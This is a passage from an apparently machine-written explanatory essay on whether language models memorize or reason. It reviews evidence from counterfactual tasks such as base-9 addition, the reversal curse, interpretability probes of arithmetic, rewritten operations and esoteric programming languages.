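# Altered tasks, reversed facts and multi-step problems as evidence that language models memorize

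## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. These programs write software, pass licensing exams in law and medicine, and answer graduate-level science questions, but they also fail at tasks that seem trivial by comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes this profile of abilities as "jagged".

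Some researchers think memorization explains much of language models' performance. In their view, a high score on a familiar task comes largely from material the model absorbed in training, and the model fails when that material doesn't cover the task. They point to three kinds of failure. Scores drop when a familiar task gets an unfamiliar rule. A model that learned a fact in one order often fails to produce it in the other. Accuracy falls as a problem requires more steps that depend on one another.

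Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that models do more than copy. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, take it as settled that models recite long passages of their training text word for word and also succeed at new tasks that recitation could not cover. It is still unclear how much of a given score comes from each ability, and whether the failures are permanent. The failures might follow from the way these systems work, or they might come from gaps in training that better training, or room to write out steps, would fix.

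### How a model learns and where it keeps what it knows

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects the next. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and developers adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The training distribution is the mix of texts and tasks in this material, including how often each kind appears.

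The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards good ones and penalizes bad ones. The scores come from human preferences when the task is ordinary conversation, and can come from automatic correctness checks when it is mathematics or code.

Pre-training scores a model on how well it predicts the next word, regardless of how it makes the prediction. Suppose the training text contains the line "47 + 38 = 85". A model that has stored the line and a model that adds the numbers can both predict 85, and they get the same score for it. Text that appears often also shapes the weights more than rare text does. Memorization is therefore a serious hypothesis about language models.

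Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can then draw on facts stored in the weights or on information in the prompt, the text that the user supplies. Researchers call the second kind in-context information. Merullo and colleagues treat using the two sources as separate abilities, like taking a closed-book exam and an open-book one. The distinction matters here because a changed rule, such as "do this sum in base 9", comes in the prompt, while the failure to reverse a fact concerns facts in the weights.

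A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. For 47 + 38 it might write that 7 and 8 make 15, so the last digit is 5 with 1 to carry, and that 4, 3 and 1 make 8. Each step becomes part of the text the model is continuing, so later steps can use earlier results. Without these steps the model has to work out the answer inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links large recent gains in mathematics, coding and science to this kind of training.

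Even a tidy chain of thought does not establish where an answer came from, because each word in the chain is itself a prediction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore look for memorization within the chain in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. A model can list ten items correctly and then give the wrong total because that number often follows the phrase just before it, and that error can make every later step wrong.

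### The argument, step by step

The argument rests on a test that Wu, Qiu and colleagues designed in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They treat a task as a function that takes an input and returns an output under certain background conditions. For addition, the input is a pair of numbers and the background condition is the number base. The default task uses the conditions most common in training text, here base 10. A counterfactual variant is the same task under different conditions, such as base 9. The default-counterfactual gap is the model's score on the default task minus its score on the variant.

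Written out as premises, the argument is this:

1. A model scores high on a default task.
2. A counterfactual variant calls for the same general procedure, at about the same difficulty, and the model understands the changed rule.
3. The model's score on the variant is much lower.
4. The best explanation is that the default score rested on stored answers, or on procedures too narrow to carry over to the variant.
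5. So high scores on default tasks are not evidence of general ability.

Base 9 makes a convenient example. It has only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In base 9, 47 + 38 is 86: 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the last digit is 6 with 1 to carry. Anyone who knows why carrying works can do this. Someone who knows only the base-10 habit writes 85. (The test needs sums of this sort. For 42 + 35 the answer is 77 in both bases, because no column reaches nine, and the base-10 habit passes unnoticed.)

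Wu and colleagues support the second premise with a comprehension check, a simpler question that tests whether the model has understood the new rule. In base 9, they ask which number comes next. After 18 the correct answer is 20, and a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10. If a model passes the check but then fails the sums, the cause is something other than misunderstanding the instruction.

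One reason to change the rule is data contamination, which means that the training text may already contain a test's questions and answers. Writing new questions would also solve that problem, but a model could still answer new base-10 sums correctly with a method that works only in base 10. Changing the rule tests whether the model is relying on such a method.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, an inference to the best explanation that is only as strong as the case against rival explanations. The variant may be harder after all, or something about the test may interfere with an ability the model does have. Linguists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what shows up on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the distinction to language models, where the format of the prompt or a limit on the output can lower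 a score. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of always reading a failed test as a missing ability. Passes call for the same caution, since one correct answer in base 9 does not establish that a model can add.

Proponents use the other two failures to strengthen the fourth premise. If a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A (the reversal curse), what it stored looks more like a piece of text than a fact. If accuracy falls as a calculation needs more successive steps, the model may be matching familiar fragments of calculations instead of running a method. Neither failure involves a changed rule, so the objection that the variant was unfairly hard does not apply in the same form, though both have other difficulties as evidence.

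The conclusion as stated is also stronger than what Wu and colleagues assert. They write that success on standard benchmarks is not "sufficient evidence" of a fully general capacity, which is a much weaker claim than saying it is not evidence. They also place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, and how much weaker their claim is depends on what lies between the two.

### The grades between memorizing and abstracting

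Verbatim recall is at one end of the range. The usual test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) adopts, is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it produces the rest exactly. The extreme case is a system that only recalls. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined one, now known as Blockhead, that looked up every reply in a gigantic memory and whose conversation nobody could tell from an adult human's. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) retells the case at the start of its discussion of present-day models. Look-up fails for anything that isn't in the table. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that runs up to 12 × 12 and has no entry for a product that involves 13.

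Even exact copying comes in more than one kind, and the title of *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) lists three. A model that continues a series of even numbers exactly as a training page did may have worked out the series rather than recalled it. Much knowledge is also neither purely memorized nor purely abstract. As Merullo and colleagues point out, a model has to memorize that Paris is the capital of France, but if it can use the fact in sentences it has never seen, it has stored more than a sentence. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) goes further and treats memorized material as something a model can build general knowledge on. Finding memorized material in a model therefore does not show that abstraction is absent.

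A model may also use a procedure tuned to frequent cases. Such a model does compute its answers and can handle inputs it has never seen, but its method assumes the usual conditions and works best on the kinds of cases most common in training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) treats the default-counterfactual gap as a special case of a wider sensitivity to how common a task is. Frequency is a matter of degree, and versions of a task can differ in frequency even when none of them is the default. Pig Latin, the children's game of moving the start of a word to its end and adding a syllable, has several variants and no official one, but some are more common in text than others.

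Some shortcuts are even narrower and predict only part of an answer. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, and its first digit depends heavily on their first digits. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Faith and Fate* that a model can learn these patterns and get parts of an answer right without working through the steps, which gives a false impression of reasoning.

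A model can produce a whole answer by combining enough shortcuts. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) call this a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. For 226 − 68, one rule favours every answer between 150 and 180, and another might favour answers that end in 8. With a few more such rules, 158 becomes the most favoured answer, though the model has neither stored it nor subtracted in columns. The fourth premise's phrase "stored answers or narrow procedures" therefore covers two different things, and evidence against stored answers doesn't rule out narrow procedures.

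At the far end is a general procedure: add each column, carry when it reaches the base, whatever the base is.

The table shows what each grade predicts for one sum, 47 + 38, in three situations. In the first, training included many similar sums but not this one. In the second, the sum is written in a form that is rare in text but requires the same column arithmetic. In the third, the rule changes. The row for shortcuts assumes that there are two. One gets the answer's last digit from the last digits of the two numbers, and the other gets the answer's first digit by adding their first digits.

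| What the model has | Unseen: 47 + 38 | Rare: 0.0047 + 0.0038 | Rule changed: 47 + 38 in base 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | A guess | A guess | A guess, or the base-10 answer if some text supplied it |
| Procedure tuned to frequent cases | 85 | 0.0085, with more errors | 85 (wrong) |
| Shortcuts for part of the answer | 75: last digit right, carry missed | 0.0075 at best | 75 (both digits wrong) |
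| General procedure | 85 | 0.0085 | 86 |

Unseen sums expose verbatim recall but can't distinguish a tuned procedure from a general one, since both give 85. Only the rare form and the changed rule can distinguish those two, and only if the questions are hard enough. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) notes that a model that gets nearly everything right on both the common and the rare version may still be sensitive to frequency, but its scores are too high to show the difference.

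A high score on fresh base-10 sums is good evidence against verbatim recall, because a look-up table would have failed. By itself, it does not show whether the ability extends to other bases. The fifth step is therefore reasonable as a claim about transfer to new rules, but it does not follow if it means that high scores show nothing beyond storage.

A single model can also use several of these means, such as recalling 50 + 50 but working out 47 + 38. Suppose it scores 95 percent in base 10 and 60 percent in base 9. If the two tasks are equally hard, the 35-point gap estimates the share of problems that the model could solve in base 10 only by narrow means. The gap doesn't estimate how often the model recited answers, because it may have memorized some sums that it could also work out. Reciting base-10 answers also doesn't explain the 60 percent score in base 9.

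Much of this debate has left the middle of the scale vague. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, give an exact definition of pattern matching, which could belong there. Two fragments of an input count as equivalent if they have appeared in at least k shared contexts and gave the same result every time. A learner that sees only inputs and results may then swap one for the other. Suppose it has seen that (4 + 3) + 6 and (5 + 2) + 6 both equal 13, and that 4 + 3 and 5 + 2 also give equal results in other sums. If it has seen (4 + 3) + 9 = 16, it can answer (5 + 2) + 9 without having seen that sum. Pattern matching is whatever a learner can do by such swaps, and the learner's coverage is the set of inputs it can reach from its training examples through a chain of them.

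Coverage depends on the data and on k, the amount of evidence required, but not on the network's design or size. If the training data contain no base-9 sums, then no chain of swaps leads to one, and a pure pattern matcher has no basis for an answer. Chang and colleagues also list ways of generalizing beyond coverage. A learner might use a property of the operation, such as the fact that the order of the numbers does not change their sum. Or it might reuse one operation in several positions, as a person does when applying the same carrying rule to the units and the tens. A general procedure for addition needs at least this kind of reuse. The definition does not settle whether, or when, language models learn to generalize in these ways.

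### A limit in principle or a gap in the data

Even if a model fails in base 9 because it uses a narrow procedure, the reason the procedure is narrow matters a great deal.

A principled limit is a failure that follows from how a kind of system works and that more or better training of the same kind would not remove. A distribution gap is a failure caused by a lack of relevant cases in the training data, and supplying those cases removes it. Dziri and colleagues lean towards a principled limit, arguing that transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, "could be inherently limited" on tasks with many dependent steps. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead hypothesize in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that the success of a chain of thought depends on how far the question lies from the training distribution, rather than on the model's design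 or size.

Zhao and colleagues back the hypothesis with an inequality:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the average error on the test questions, and R_train is the average error on the n training examples. B is the largest error possible on any one question. Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality is meant to hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

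The inequality sets an upper bound on error, so it guarantees good results close to the training data but does not predict bad results far from it. Once Δ reaches one half, the middle term alone equals B, which the average error can never exceed, so the inequality no longer restricts the error. A model with a general procedure for addition could score perfectly in a base it had never seen, with Δ at 1, and the inequality would still hold. Experiments are needed to show that models do fail far from their training data.

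The two readings predict different results when developers add some base-9 sums to the training data. If the failure is a distribution gap, the model should improve on base-9 sums in general, including those held out of training. If it is a principled limit, the model should improve only on the added examples and very similar sums, and fail again on sums that differ a little more, such as those with longer numbers or a new base. The number of examples needed also matters. A model that improves after a handful has learned something general from them, but if it needs nearly every possible case, it has only memorized more answers and has hardly closed the gap.

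Model size is a weaker test. The strict data reading predicts that a larger model with the same training data will fail in the same places. Under a principled limit, a larger network may solve somewhat deeper problems, but it should still fail at some depth. In practice, newer models differ from older ones in size, data and training method at once, so it is rarely clear which of the three caused a better score.

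Written steps are more informative because they separate two fundamental limits that people often confuse. The first limit applies to latent reasoning. A network does a bounded amount of work before each word, so it cannot complete a long enough calculation before a single word. Writing the steps out gets around that limit because each step becomes a small problem of its own. The second limit applies to word-by-word generation itself. Dziri and colleagues think that early errors compound as a calculation goes on, and that a step-by-step solution does not remove the difficulty. If they are right, written steps should help on short problems and stop helping on long ones. If the cause is instead a distribution gap, steps should help when the training text contained similar worked solutions, and do little for problems, even short ones, whose solutions look unfamiliar.

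Some failures, such as the reversal curse, can be described as either a limit in principle or a gap, depending on what one takes the system to be. Chang and colleagues hold that pattern matching inherently cannot get from a relation to its reverse without evidence in the data that the two go together. The failure is therefore a limit in principle for a pure pattern matcher, whatever its size. A developer who can add the reversed sentences to the training text can treat the same failure as a gap. Which description fits a language model depends on whether the model does only pattern matching, in Chang and colleagues' sense.

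## Arithmetic, code and games under changed rules

The best-known evidence for a default-counterfactual gap comes from experiments by Wu and colleagues in 2023. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2. None of these was a reasoning model, so Wu and colleagues ran nearly every task both with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt.

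In their notation, f is the task, x the input and w the background conditions. One part of the prompt states the task and the input, and another part states the conditions. The model's answer is the continuation y with the highest probability:

h(f, w, x) = argmax_y P(y | prompt(f, x), prompt(w))

Moving from the default task to the variant changes only prompt(w), which for addition names the base.

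In base 9, 27 + 62 = 100. In the right-hand column, 7 and 2 make nine, so the last digit is 0 and 1 is carried. In the next column, 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine again, which gives another 0 and another carry. (In base 10, the two numbers are 25 and 56, and they add up to 81, or 9 × 9.) A model that recites the base-10 answer to 27 + 62 writes 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

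Wu and colleagues tested models only on base-9 sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers. A model that always gave the base-10 answer would score zero, so any correct answers must come from something else.

### Eleven tasks and their scores

The table lists GPT-4's percentage scores on all eleven tasks. The scores come from prompts that asked for steps, except for writing programs, where Wu and colleagues never asked for them. A range covers scores on several versions of the changed rule.

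| Task | Changed rule | Default | Variant | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Python that counts positions from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing programs | The same | 82.5 | 40.5 | As above |
| Finding a sentence's main subject and verb | English with another word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
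| Logical deduction | Premises that contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
| Locating objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Placing guitar chords | Strings tuned differently | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling notes of a famous tune | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
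| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One matching rule inverted | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 100 percent of the base-10 sums right and 23.4 percent of the base-9 sums. Under the usual and changed rules respectively, it scored 58.4 and 18.6 percent on program outputs, 73.8 and 50.0 percent on chess, and 100 and 21 percent on SET. Asking for steps raised the score under the changed rules on all four tasks but did not close the gap on any of them.

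Half of the 400 chess openings were legal, so random guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-4 could state the new positions of the knights and bishops every time, but it did barely better than chance at judging whether the moves that followed were legal.

The programming task uses a version of Python changed only so that the first item of a list has index 1 instead of 0. Index 4 of the string "qrstu" is then "t", while in ordinary Python it is "u". Languages such as MATLAB and R already count this way. Wu and colleagues again kept only the cases where the two conventions give different outputs, so a model that ignored the change would get nothing right.

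In the card game SET, each card shows one, two or three symbols with a color, a shape and a shading. Three cards make a set if each of these four features is the same on all three cards or different on all three. The inverted rule changes only the condition on number, so that exactly two of the cards must have the same number of symbols. GPT-4 saw a board of twelve cards, received two cards of a set and had to name the third. Under the normal rule, the two cards determine the third. Under the inverted rule, the third card's number can take either of two values, so a player also has to check which of the two candidates is on the board. This extra search may explain part of the drop from 100 to 61 percent.

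### What the comprehension check can rule out

In the base-9 check, Wu and colleagues asked language models which number follows each of 200 numbers. Half ended in 8, where adding one requires a carry, and half ended in 0, where it doesn't.

A model that ignored the instruction and kept counting in base 10 would still get the second half right and score 50 percent on the check. Claude scored 47.5 percent and PaLM-2 scored 53.5 percent. Both models got under 3 percent of the base-9 sums right with either prompt, but their check scores suggest they may never have switched to base 9, so their results on the sums are weak evidence about whether they could add.

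GPT-4, by contrast, missed 20 of the 200 questions. Even if every miss fell on a number ending in 8, it carried correctly on 80 of the 100 such numbers, about twice its success rate on the sums. Misreading the instruction can't explain most of that gap, but it could explain some of it, since a model may follow a new rule in a one-step question and slip back into the old one halfway through a longer calculation.

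### Results that don't fit pure recitation

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 82.3 percent in base 8, 63.0 in base 16, 38.4 in base 11 and 23.4 in base 9. It would have scored zero in all of these if it could only give base-10 answers, and about the same in every base if it had a general procedure. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use all the time, than in 9 and 11, which hardly anyone uses. Distance from base 10 doesn't explain this order, because 9 and 11 are the closest to 10 and had the lowest scores.

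Familiarity had the same effect in other tasks. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", which rock and metal guitarists use routinely. Among the changed compass systems, it did best with the one that swaps north and south, and some plotting software also inverts its vertical axis. Wu and colleagues also took 1,204 unaltered problems from the logic task, asked each model which premises it took to be true, and tested whether these beliefs predicted success. The models did better with true premises, and also when the right verdict on a conclusion matched what they believed about it, even though the validity of a deduction does not depend on the facts.

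These effects look like memorization, but other results suggest that models use a common ability for the default task and its variant. Making a task harder, with longer numbers or fewer cards given in SET, lowered both scores. On a retuned guitar, GPT-4 was better at placing the chord types that it placed well on a normally tuned one. Models that did better on a default task mostly did better on its variant, so Wu and colleagues advise against discarding ordinary benchmarks. Locating objects was the exception. When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 had the best default score of the four models and the largest drop, while some of the changes hardly lowered PaLM-2's score.

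Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 82.3 to 60.2 percent in base 8, and PaLM-2 fell from 23.4 to 1.2 percent in base 16. Wu and colleagues suggest that the request may imply that an easy problem is hard, leading the model to overcomplicate it, or that the model may have memorized the answers without being able to derive them. The second explanation would fit GPT-4's result in base 8. Much of its higher score might then come from memorized base-8 sums, which would mean that scores on altered tasks can reflect memorization too.

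The result that matters most for the choice between a limit in principle and a gap in the data is the effect of examples. Wu and colleagues put worked sums in the prompt and left the model's weights alone. With one example, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6 to 48.1 percent. It reached 67.0 with two, 79.7 with four, 85.8 with eight and 88.4 with sixteen. Base 8 reached 99.9 percent, level with base 10, while bases 11 and 16 ended at 86.9 and 88.7. (A single example made those two bases worse, perhaps because they use letters as digits.)

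Wu and colleagues reasonably stress that the gains flatten out before the gap closes, and they doubt that more examples would close it. But sixteen worked sums supply the answers to almost none of the 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9. GPT-4 must have learned something general from the examples, or they must have prompted it to use something it had already learned. Most of the base-9 gap therefore reflected an ability that had to be brought out, and only the last 11 points or so remain as possible evidence that the ability was incomplete.

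Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some variants may be too hard and others too easy. Some may be harder for reasons unrelated to memorization. Base 11 has an extra digit, for example, and base-9 sums have more digits on average. Similarly, a musician asked to name a note of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose, which takes two steps instead of one. Other variants may be too easy because they appear in training text, though nobody knows how often, or because a model can convert them back to the default. If a logic puzzle's premises replace "dogs" with "headphones", a model can change the word back and solve the familiar puzzle.

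Wu and colleagues hold that reasoning and reciting coexist. As evidence of reciting, they note that GPT-4's accuracy falls more slowly in base 10 than in other bases as sums get longer. Stored answers can't be the main reason, because GPT-4 got 83.4 percent of four-digit base-10 sums right and there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. An addition procedure tuned to base 10 by training explains the pattern better.

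### How models add numbers internally

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so outsiders can't look for such a procedure there. Researchers in a field called interpretability have instead looked inside smaller open models. One result is the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied how a model represents a digit while it computes. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000, such as 327 + 471. They recorded the network's activity at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. The model has 26 layers, which process the text one after another. At layer 15, the activity for sums with different first digits was still mixed together. By layer 25, it had separated into clusters, one for each digit, arranged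 roughly in a circle.

To test the circle, they trained probes, which are small programs that read a quantity off a network's activity. The simplest one that worked projects the activity x onto a plane by means of two learned directions, w₁ and w₂, and takes the angle as the digit:

θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x), digit = 10θ / 2π

In the last layers, this probe recovered the model's next digit about 92 percent of the time, matching a far more flexible probe. A probe that looked for the digits along a straight line did poorly.

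A second set of probes recovered the first digit of the *correct* answer with over 90 percent accuracy, although the model got half of the test sums wrong. To check whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where other probes could already read the digits of both numbers almost perfectly. A probe that could add should have found the correct answer there, but the answer became readable only in later layers. Sun and colleagues think it's more likely that the model contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes clean up, than that it "knows" the right answer and fails to write it.

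Carrying can distinguish a shortcut from a full method of addition. According to a summary in *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), Baeumel and colleagues (2025) found that models decide whether to carry by looking ahead only one digit. In 347 + 258, the hundreds digit is 5, or 6 if the tens column carries. The tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to nine, so they carry only if the units do. The units do carry, which makes the answer 605, but a method that looks only one column to the right can't determine this. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in the next column, only ten add up to nine, so looking ahead one digit is enough for the other 90.

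The model follows a procedure in the sense that it computes sums it has never seen, by steps that researchers can partly trace. The probes that Sun and colleagues trained on bare sums also spotted errors with over 80 percent accuracy when the same model added numbers within a word problem. But none of these studies found the schoolbook method, which repeats one rule in every column and lets the base change. A circle with ten stations suits base 10, where 0 follows 9, but base 9 would need a circle with nine. The one-digit lookahead checks for a nine, and in base 9 it would have to check for an eight. If larger models add in a similar way, they should be nearly perfect in base 10 and have to improvise in other bases, which is roughly what GPT-4 did. That is an extrapolation, since Sun and colleagues studied base-10 sums in small models. It also applies only to latent reasoning, because a model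 that writes out its columns can apply a rule that its internal shortcuts don't contain.

### Other bases and other digits

Researchers have repeated this kind of test on newer models, many of them reasoning models. A lower score on these tests can mean that the model lacks an abstract procedure, or that it has the procedure but handles the notation too poorly to apply it.

Some language models can understand the idea of an unusual number base. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) made pairs of tiny puzzles that differ in a single feature. In one puzzle, A B stands for 51, A C for 57 and D B for 41, and the solver has to work out that D C stands for 47. They wrote versions in every base from 4 to 19. GPT-3.5 struggled when the base changed, but GPT-4 and o1-mini, an early reasoning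 model from OpenAI, could solve the puzzles. The puzzles require hardly any calculation, though, so solving them shows that a model understands what a base is but is little evidence that it can compute in one.

The broadest recent test of actual calculation comes from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared base 7 with base 10 in eight open reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights. The test covered addition and multiplication of numbers with one to ten digits, and each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems per condition. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40 percent of the problems.

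Those two figures exaggerate the effect of the base because the operation differs as well, and multiplication is harder than addition in any base. Still, base-7 multiplication had the highest unsolved share of the four combinations, including base-10 multiplication. The limit of 10,240 output tokens per attempt may have contributed, since multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a hundred single-digit products, many of which are written differently in base 7 than in base 10 (5 × 6 is 42 in base 7).

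The smallest model solved only 8 percent of three-digit sums in base 7 on its first attempt, but it solved 98 percent at least once in 32 attempts. Such a sum has nearly 600 possible answers, so 32 blind guesses would rarely include the right one. The model can add in base 7, but it seldom gets through a whole sum without a mistake. It never succeeded at base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits, though Liu and colleagues point out that 32 failures don't prove that a model could never succeed. The addition result is hard to explain by memorization, because a model that only had base-10 habits would fail the same way every time.

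Reddy and colleagues kept the rules of arithmetic the same but changed the digits, rewriting 336 base-10 problems in twenty other scripts, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil, which have their own signs for 0 to 9. The four large models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B) could mostly read these numbers, naming the script correctly 94 to 96 percent of the time and converting numbers into the familiar digits 77 to 92 percent of the time. But on arithmetic in the same scripts, their accuracy fell by 66 to 87 percent on average.

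Ignorance of the notation is unlikely to explain this, at least for the scripts that a model converted without error. The models could convert the digits and could calculate, but failed when a question required both. Naming the script made no difference. A table matching the unfamiliar digits to familiar ones helped more than any other hint. In the statistical model that Reddy and colleagues fitted, however, the table raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only about 1.8, while writing the problem in Devanagari cut the odds by a factor of about seven.

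Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from the drop. Reddy and colleagues deliberately didn't prompt the models to reason step by step, which would be the natural way to convert first and then calculate. They also counted a correct value in the wrong format as an error. Tokenization also affected the scores, which were lower for scripts whose digits split into more tokens.

Punctuation also affected the models' arithmetic. Much of Europe and Latin America writes 922.436,38 for what Americans write as 922,436.38. When the models had to answer in the same format as the question, they did worst with the European and Latin American format. Reddy and colleagues noticed that digit groups separated by periods in training text are often IP addresses, which people don't add. Including example problems in the prompt raised scores by 20 to 60 percent, so most of this failure came from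 the lack of a cue about what the punctuation meant.

### Altered operations and disguised languages

Tests can also use rule changes that are unlikely to appear in any training text. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes simple calculations from a well-known set of school problems and changes what they mean in nine ways. In one version the plus sign means multiplication, so 123 + 10 is 1,230. In another, the digits 1 and 2 swap places in the question and again in the result, so 123 + 10 becomes 213 + 20, which is 233, and the final answer is 133. Other versions add a constant, reverse the digits, make the result negative or convert it to another base. A program generates new questions for each test, so a model can't have seen them.

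Their design separates applying a rule from discovering it. The model gets a description of the rule, or examples that follow it, or both. With neither, GPT-5 scored 19.8 percent, which is simply the share of questions where ordinary arithmetic happens to give the right answer. The other scores were these:

| Model | Rule only | 512 examples only | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 87.2 | 96.4 |
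| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 65.2 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.7 | 51.1 | 81.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.5 | 38.7 | 72.2 |

The two GPT-5 models are trained to reason at length before they answer. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, are not, though they were also asked to work step by step.

GPT-5's score of 96.4 percent is strong evidence against pure recitation, since the rules contradict nearly everything the model learned about arithmetic. It gained 12.7 points from seeing examples along with the rule, which suggests that the description alone was sometimes ambiguous. O'Brien and colleagues sorted the smaller models' errors and found that, with few examples, Qwen2.5 72B often reverted to ordinary arithmetic, as we would expect if it were reciting. With more examples it reverted less and made new kinds of mistakes as it tried to apply the unfamiliar rule. Swapping or reversing digits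 still triggered many reversions after 512 examples, whereas adding a constant or changing the sign caused little trouble.

The researchers also tried to fix this failure by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 2,500 sets of examples for each of the nine rules. Accuracy on the training questions rose by up to 60.6 points, but on new questions it rose much less, and for swapped digits it fell by 21.4 points. Only the rule that makes the result negative carried over well to new questions, with a gain of 55.1 points. When they left one rule out of training, the model clearly improved on that rule only if it was the negative-result rule, which is very simple. When they left out swapped digits, accuracy on that rule fell by 25.5 points.

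By the standard for a distribution gap, this result counts against the idea that supplying the missing cases solves the problem. However, it comes from one small model, and all the training examples came from a single random seed. The seed controls details such as which digits trade places, so the examples may have varied too little to teach the general rule. Specialized training can also lower scores. A version of Qwen2.5 7B that Alibaba had adapted to mathematics scored 20.4 percent with 64 examples and no stated rule, compared with 34.7 percent for the general version.

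Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the discovery of rules with ten problems from linguistics olympiads, contests in which high-school students work out how an unknown language forms its number words. Such words usually leave the arithmetic unstated. English "twenty-nine" means 20 + 9, the Bengali word for 29 means 30 − 1, and the Birom word, from Nigeria, means 2 × 12 + 5. When the researchers wrote the plus and times signs into the puzzles, o1-mini solved practically all of them. It did much worse when they left the operations unstated, and replacing the usual signs with invented ones gave no reliable improvement. The model evidently could do the arithmetic but failed to guess that two adjacent words might stand for an operation. This failure is closer to a lack of abstraction than anything in the base-9 results, although ten problems are a small sample.

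Telling o1-mini the name of the language improved its score on these puzzles. The improvement may come from memorization, because a model that knows some Bengali, for example, can use what it remembers instead of working out the rule.

LingOly-TOO, a 2025 benchmark, removes this kind of help by respelling the words in 82 olympiad problems about little-known languages, which makes the language unrecognizable but keeps the logic of the puzzle intact. Of the eleven models tested, Claude 3.7 did best, answering 43.6 percent of the disguised questions correctly. Every model did better with the original spelling, and the gap tended to be larger for languages with more text available.

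This test deliberately removes the solver's familiarity with the language. A lower score on the disguised version therefore shows that part of the original score came from that familiarity, but not that the rest of the ability is absent. As a control, the designers deleted information needed to solve the puzzles, so that reasoning couldn't solve them. OpenAI's o1-preview still got about 7 percent of the questions right in the original spelling and less than 1 percent in the disguised one. Since neither version could be solved, a difference in difficulty can't explain the extra correct answers in the original spelling. They come from stored knowledge or from guesses that such knowledge makes possible, and they are a modest share of the model's overall score on the puzzles.

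### Code in languages that few people use

The largest drop in scores in recent work is in programming. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 programming problems and asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages, which programmers invented as jokes or challenges. The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2 percent, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98, where the program is a grid and the computer moves across it in any direction. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.

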